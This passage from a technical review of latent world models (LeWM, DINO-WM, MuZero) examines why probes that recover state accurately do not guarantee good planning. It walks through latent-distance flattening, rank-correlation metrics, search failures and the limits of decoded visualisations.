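In TwoRoom, linear probes for the agent's position did equally well on LeWM and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 and a mean squared error of 0.008 for both. But PLDM reached 97% of the goals and LeWM 87%. DINO-WM reached every goal, although its linear probe was much worse, with a correlation of 0.824. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports similar success rates over three seeds, of 95% for PLDM, 86% for LeWM and 100% for DINO-WM.

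Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM's representation is no less informative than PLDM's, so something else, such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure, must explain LeWM's weaker performance in TwoRoom. They also suspect that SIGReg is poorly suited to TwoRoom. This is compatible with their conclusion, because poorly arranged latents could make the distances between them misleading without affecting the probe's results.

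*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* makes a more controlled comparison of four versions of LeWM, each trained on Push-T for one epoch, none of which collapsed. The researchers extended ordinary LeWM with small networks whose errors also train the encoder. One network recovers the action from two successive latents. Another predicts the demonstrated action from the current latent and the goal's latent. DA-LeWM has both. A further version also predicts reward and value, but a coding mistake gave it the wrong targets.

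| Version | Probe R² for the state | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with action recovery | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All added networks | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

The R² of the action probes also differed by at most 0.03 between these models, so probe scores alone gave no reason to prefer DA-LeWM.

### Measuring whether the planner ranks plans correctly

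The rank correlation in the table, which the researchers call Plan-Real Spearman, tests the distances directly. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, the program draws 64 random action sequences. It ranks them once by latent cost and once by how far from the goal they end up in the simulator. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of plan $i$, and no plans tie, the correlation for $n$ plans is

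$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The reported score is the average over the 30 pairs.

The correlation treats all ranks alike, but a planner's choice depends mostly on the top ones. With four plans, swapping either the best two or the worst two gives a correlation of $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, but only the first swap makes the planner pick the wrong plan.

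Adding action recovery to LeWM raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.42 and the success rate by about 15 percentage points, which supports the idea that the distances were the problem. The correlation does not explain the remaining differences in success, because it is nearly the same for the three modified versions, while their success rates range from 64.0% to 92.7%.

The researchers' definition of the real cost may be part of the reason. They add up the squared errors in the agent's position and velocity and in the block's position and angle, without weighting them. Success requires a position error below 20 units and an angle error below 20 degrees. A position error of 20 units adds 400 to the cost, but an angle error of 20 degrees, or 0.35 radians, adds only 0.12. A model could therefore become much better at turning the block without any visible change in its rank correlation.

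The researchers also followed the correlation through the CEM search. For LeWM, it fell from 0.40 among the first round's plans to 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30. For DA-LeWM, it fell from 0.54 to 0.25 and then to −0.01. By the end, latent distance is almost no help in identifying the best of the surviving plans.

Their theory explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that the distance between two encoded latents is always between $\mu$ and $L$ times the real distance, and that the last predicted latent is off by at most $\varepsilon$. A plan that really ends at distance $c$ from the goal then has a latent distance between $\mu c - \varepsilon$ and $Lc + \varepsilon$. Plan $i$ is therefore certain to rank ahead of plan $j$ only if

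$$\mu\,c_j > L\,c_i + 2\varepsilon$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a plan that ends 5 units from the goal is certain to beat only those that end more than 12 units away. As the search narrows, the plans end closer together, and the condition fails for most pairs. This may do little harm, since any of 30 good plans will do, but it would matter if the 30 included a few failures.

The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might change the order of the versions. The large gap was also measured early in training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues report for LeWM. The comparison still shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee good planning, because after one epoch a probe explained 90% of the variance in LeWM's state while its planner failed half the time.

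### When latent distance stops growing

Singh measured the distances themselves, using a reproduction of LeWM trained on TwoRoom. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.72 units. Singh then encoded frames with the agent in 120 different positions and compared all 7,140 pairs:

| True distance between positions | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
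| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The latent distance rises steeply at first, levels off and then falls slightly. The 192 numbers in this model's latent have an average spread of about 1, so two unrelated latents should be about $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart. The latents of positions only 50 units apart are already that far apart. Beyond 50 units, latent distance barely helps the planner distinguish a position fairly close to the goal from one on the far side of the environment.

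Its failures fit this pattern. When the goal was 100 frames away, the planner reached every goal less than 60 units from the start, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent ended further from the goal than it started. The dynamics model is unlikely to be the main cause, because its predictions stayed close to the real latents for 75 steps and the planner looks only 25 steps ahead.

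Singh then changed the planner's cost but kept the same encoder, dynamics model and search. One new cost uses the probe to turn both latents into positions and measures the distance between the two positions. The other uses the head that estimates how many frames apart two latents are. This cost needs no position labels.

| Cost | Goals reached, 100 frames away |
|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% |
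| Distance between decoded positions | 88% |
| Estimated number of frames | 98% |

This is the clearest evidence that the latents contained the information the planner needed and that the distance did not use it. The planner ran on the same 50 episodes with each of the three cost functions. With the head, it reached 37 goals that it missed with the distance and missed only one that it reached with the distance, so chance cannot explain the difference.

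The head's estimates make the best cost, although their correlation with true distance was only 0.82, compared with 0.99 for decoded positions. A wall divides TwoRoom, so two positions on either side of it can be close together but have a long path between them. For pairs at the same true distance, the head's estimate was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. The distance between decoded positions doesn't account for the wall at all. This difference may explain why the head's cost works best, but three costs are too few to prove it.

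Singh found the same flattening in the weights that Maes and colleagues released. With these weights, using decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the head reached only 34%, even after training on both predicted and encoded latents. Which cost works better therefore also depends on the dynamics model.

These results come from one simple environment and a single training run per model, which limits how far they generalise but doesn't weaken the comparison of costs within one model. Singh's comparison between models is much less secure. Across four models, success on distant goals followed the quality of the distances exactly, but the models also differed in how many past frames they used and in how their training processed pixels and actions. Singh adds that models with less accurate one-step predictions succeeded more often, but the figures only partly support this. The model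 with the largest relative error, 0.829, did reach the most goals (80%), but the model with the smallest, 0.116, reached 26%, more than the 14% reached by the model with an error of 0.410.

Two later papers found similar problems. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that LeWM's cost follows physical distance only near the goal, even on a simple task. It proposes measuring distance along the surface the latents lie on. In the corridor example, this distance would follow the coil instead of cutting across it, so it would rise steadily with $\Delta$.

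*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) studied a U-shaped maze, where reaching the goal can require first moving away from it. The researchers drew the ball at every permitted position, encoded the images and measured each latent's distance from the goal's latent. For both encoders they tested, ranking the positions by this distance gave a different order from ranking them by the length of the shortest permitted path to the goal. The researchers used no dynamics model, so prediction errors cannot explain the mismatch. They note that planning further ahead can reveal the benefit of a detour, but it also gives the planner more sequences to search and lets prediction errors build up.

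### Blaming the search or the predictions instead

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, offer a rival explanation for LeWM's failures. They replaced its dynamics model with the real simulator, which gave the planner exact predictions of where each action sequence would lead, and kept the encoder, the cost function and the search. Over 600 episodes, success in TwoRoom went from 87.7% to 85.5%. In the cube task it rose from 66.2% to 76.8%. Inaccurate predictions therefore explain some of the failures in the cube task but apparently none of those in TwoRoom.

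In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, no sequence the search evaluated at either planning stage would have reached the goal. The same was true of 127 of the 139 failures with the cube. When the search included successful sequences, the cost nearly always ranked one of them first. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search is the bottleneck.

The experiment rules out the dynamics model as the cause of failure more convincingly than it rules out the distance. CEM draws each round of plans around the lowest-cost plans of the previous round, so a misleading cost can steer the search away from the goal until no good plans remain. Singh's experiment suggests this happens, because the same kind of search found distant goals once the cost had changed. Gao and colleagues' remedy doesn't settle the question either, because it both starts the search from a similar demonstration and adds a learned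 score to the cost. Together these changes raised success to 99.2% in TwoRoom and 94.7% with the cube.

In other cases the predictions are wrong, and a decoder can show it. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to open a door. The decoded prediction for the planner's lowest-cost plan shows the door wide open. When the plan was run in the simulator, the door opened much less, and the cost was 1.67 instead of the predicted 0.79. A known solution had a higher predicted cost, 1.00, but reached the goal. Both pictures come from the same decoder, one from the predicted latent and one from the latent of the real final frame, so they differ only because the prediction was wrong.

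The same paper tested DINO-WM on 112 tasks from Metaworld, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. The predicted latent distances to the goal were low for all the chosen plans, so they did not separate successes from failures, but distances computed from the frames the robot actually reached did separate them. The distance measure was therefore good enough here, but the search kept finding plans that the model overrated. A rollout under recorded actions would probably have missed this problem, as it did when Caselli and colleagues tested their hierarchical planner.

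More accurate predictions don't reliably fix such problems. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) followed a pretrained Push-T model through five more epochs of training. From starting positions that were rare in the training data, success rose from 80% to 89% after one epoch but ended at 87.5%, even though prediction error fell throughout. Before the extra training, however, the model predicted less accurately and planned worse from rare positions than from common ones. Prediction error may therefore be more useful for finding where a given model will fail than for choosing between models.

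### When recoverable information is enough

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They consider a world whose state $s$ consists of independent Gaussian variables that drift over time. The encoder sees only images of this world. It learns to give successive images similar latents while keeping the latents Gaussian, with equal spread in every direction. They prove that the best possible encoder then satisfies

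$$z = Qs$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Rotations don't change distances, so for a state $s$ and a goal $g$

$$\lVert Qs - Qg \rVert = \lVert s - g \rVert$$

A planner that compares latents will therefore choose the same actions as one that uses the true state, as long as rotating the latent space doesn't change its cost function. Distance to an encoded goal meets this condition.

They tested the idea on Reacher, whose state is two joint angles, with an encoder that outputs two numbers. When they trained it on angles drawn at random from a Gaussian, a linear probe recovered the angles with an R² of up to 0.95. To test planning, they drew a straight line between the latents of a start image and a goal image, and looked up the image whose latent was nearest to each point on the line. They then measured how much longer the resulting movement was than the shortest one. Over 30 pairs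 of images, the encoder's latents did about as well as the true joint angles. Across all their encoders, the movements were shorter when a linear probe recovered the angles more accurately.

This seems to contradict the Push-T and TwoRoom results, where recoverability was high and planning was poor. The difference lies in what else the latent may contain. Suppose a latent consists of a linear transformation of the state, $As$, and some other numbers $w$. Its squared distance from the goal's latent is

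$$\lVert A(s - g)\rVert^2 + \lVert w - w_g \rVert^2$$

A probe can undo $A$ and ignore $w$, but a planner that uses latent distance can do neither. Under the assumptions of Klindt and colleagues, $A$ must be a rotation, and the latent can't contain $w$ because it has the same number of dimensions as the state. LeWM, however, uses 192 dimensions for the two coordinates of TwoRoom.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) shows how much $A$ can vary without such assumptions. Suppose the agent's latent is $(0, 0)$ and two goals lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the first is nearer. Multiplying the first number of every latent by 3 puts the goals at distances of 3 and 2, so the second is now nearer. The dynamics model can adjust to this change and predict just as accurately, and a linear probe can recover just as much. SIGReg penalizes the change because the latents would no longer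 be equally spread. With this constraint, the theorem can determine distances that prediction alone leaves undetermined.

SIGReg may cause the opposite problem when the state has few dimensions. If LeWM encoded TwoRoom's two coordinates linearly, the latents would fill only two of 192 directions, which SIGReg penalises. The encoder can lower the penalty by bending the surface the latents lie on, or by encoding details unrelated to position. Either would make distances level off, as in the corridor example. Singh does not identify the cause, but this explanation would also fit the finding that the reproduction with the higher effective rank had the flatter distances.

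The training data also matter. Klindt and colleagues repeated the Reacher experiment with frames from a trained policy, whose joint angles are far from Gaussian. In the best case, a probe recovered each angle with an R² of about 0.8, but a linear function of the angles explained only half of the variance in the latent. The movements planned with this encoder were also longer. LeWM's recordings also come from agents that pursue goals or follow simple rules, so they are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions.

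Even a perfect rotation of the state would not have solved TwoRoom completely. It would reproduce the straight-line distance between positions, and Singh's planner missed 12% of distant goals even with decoded positions. The Reacher test had no walls, dynamics model or search, so it measured only whether the latent space was laid out like the space of joint angles.

### Poor pictures and good play

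Some agents make good decisions with latents that look bad. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and used PCA to plot their latents, which had four or eight numbers. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, they encoded every observation of a successful episode, then encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics model predict the later latents. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region of the latent space. The agents still learned to solve the task.

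MuZero can tolerate this mismatch because it never compares a predicted latent with an encoded one. In line with value equivalence, it trains its value network on both predicted and encoded latents, so the network can learn to estimate values in both regions. LeWM's planner measures the distance from a predicted latent to an encoded goal, so the same mismatch would probably ruin its plans.

de Vries and colleagues also let the agents see the real state only every few steps. All versions still solved MountainCar when they saw it every tenth step. One of them, trained with a penalty that pulls predicted latents towards encoded ones, managed with no new observation for 200 steps. This suggests that the mismatch does limit how far ahead MuZero can predict, although each version had only one run.

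Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, went further and decoded MuZero's latents into pictures for Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. Their decoder is not separate in the sense used for SGF and LeWM. They minimise a single loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

in which $L_d$ is the decoder's error and $L_c$ penalises differences between predicted and encoded latents. They mention no stop-gradient, and they describe the decoder's error as a way to improve the dynamics model. The pictures may therefore show more than an ordinary MuZero latent would contain. Average scores changed little in Pong, from 20.07 without the decoder to 19.65 with it.

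Even with this help and a weight of $\lambda_d = 25$ on the decoder's error in the Atari games, the decoded pictures were often poor. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the ball was missing even from pictures decoded from *real* frames. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which would hardly be possible without information about the ball's position, so the latent almost certainly encoded the ball in a form that the decoder did not reproduce. In Pong, the agent played nearly perfectly although the decoded ball was blurred.

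The pictures got worse as the dynamics model predicted further ahead, especially for small moving objects. During training the model predicted only five steps ahead, and in the Atari games the decoded sequences stayed close to the real ones for about that long. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions MuZero considered during its search. Legal positions came out clearly, but impossible ones, such as a position after a stone had landed on an occupied point, were blurred. The search can reach such positions because it has no access to the rules after the first move. Despite the blur, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game should have ended.

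Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero copes with its errors by averaging. Its search scores a move by the mean of many predicted values, so if the true value is $\mu$ and the errors are $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the score is

$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

When averaged, errors of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 cancel out, but errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 leave the score 0.2 too high. Averaging reduced the error considerably in Go but made no difference in Pong, because the values there were consistently off in the same direction. The error in Pong still stayed within limits. An error that affects all moves equally is harmless, since MuZero only has to find the best move. The claim that planning corrects the model's mistakes therefore holds better for Go than for Pong.

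Averaging also has limits. When Guei and colleagues let the agents consider more positions per move, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of positions. The decoder also had the most trouble with moving objects in those two games, even in real frames. With one model per game, this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that poor decoded images can be harmless when an agent looks only a few steps ahead and can indicate a real problem when it relies on much longer predictions.
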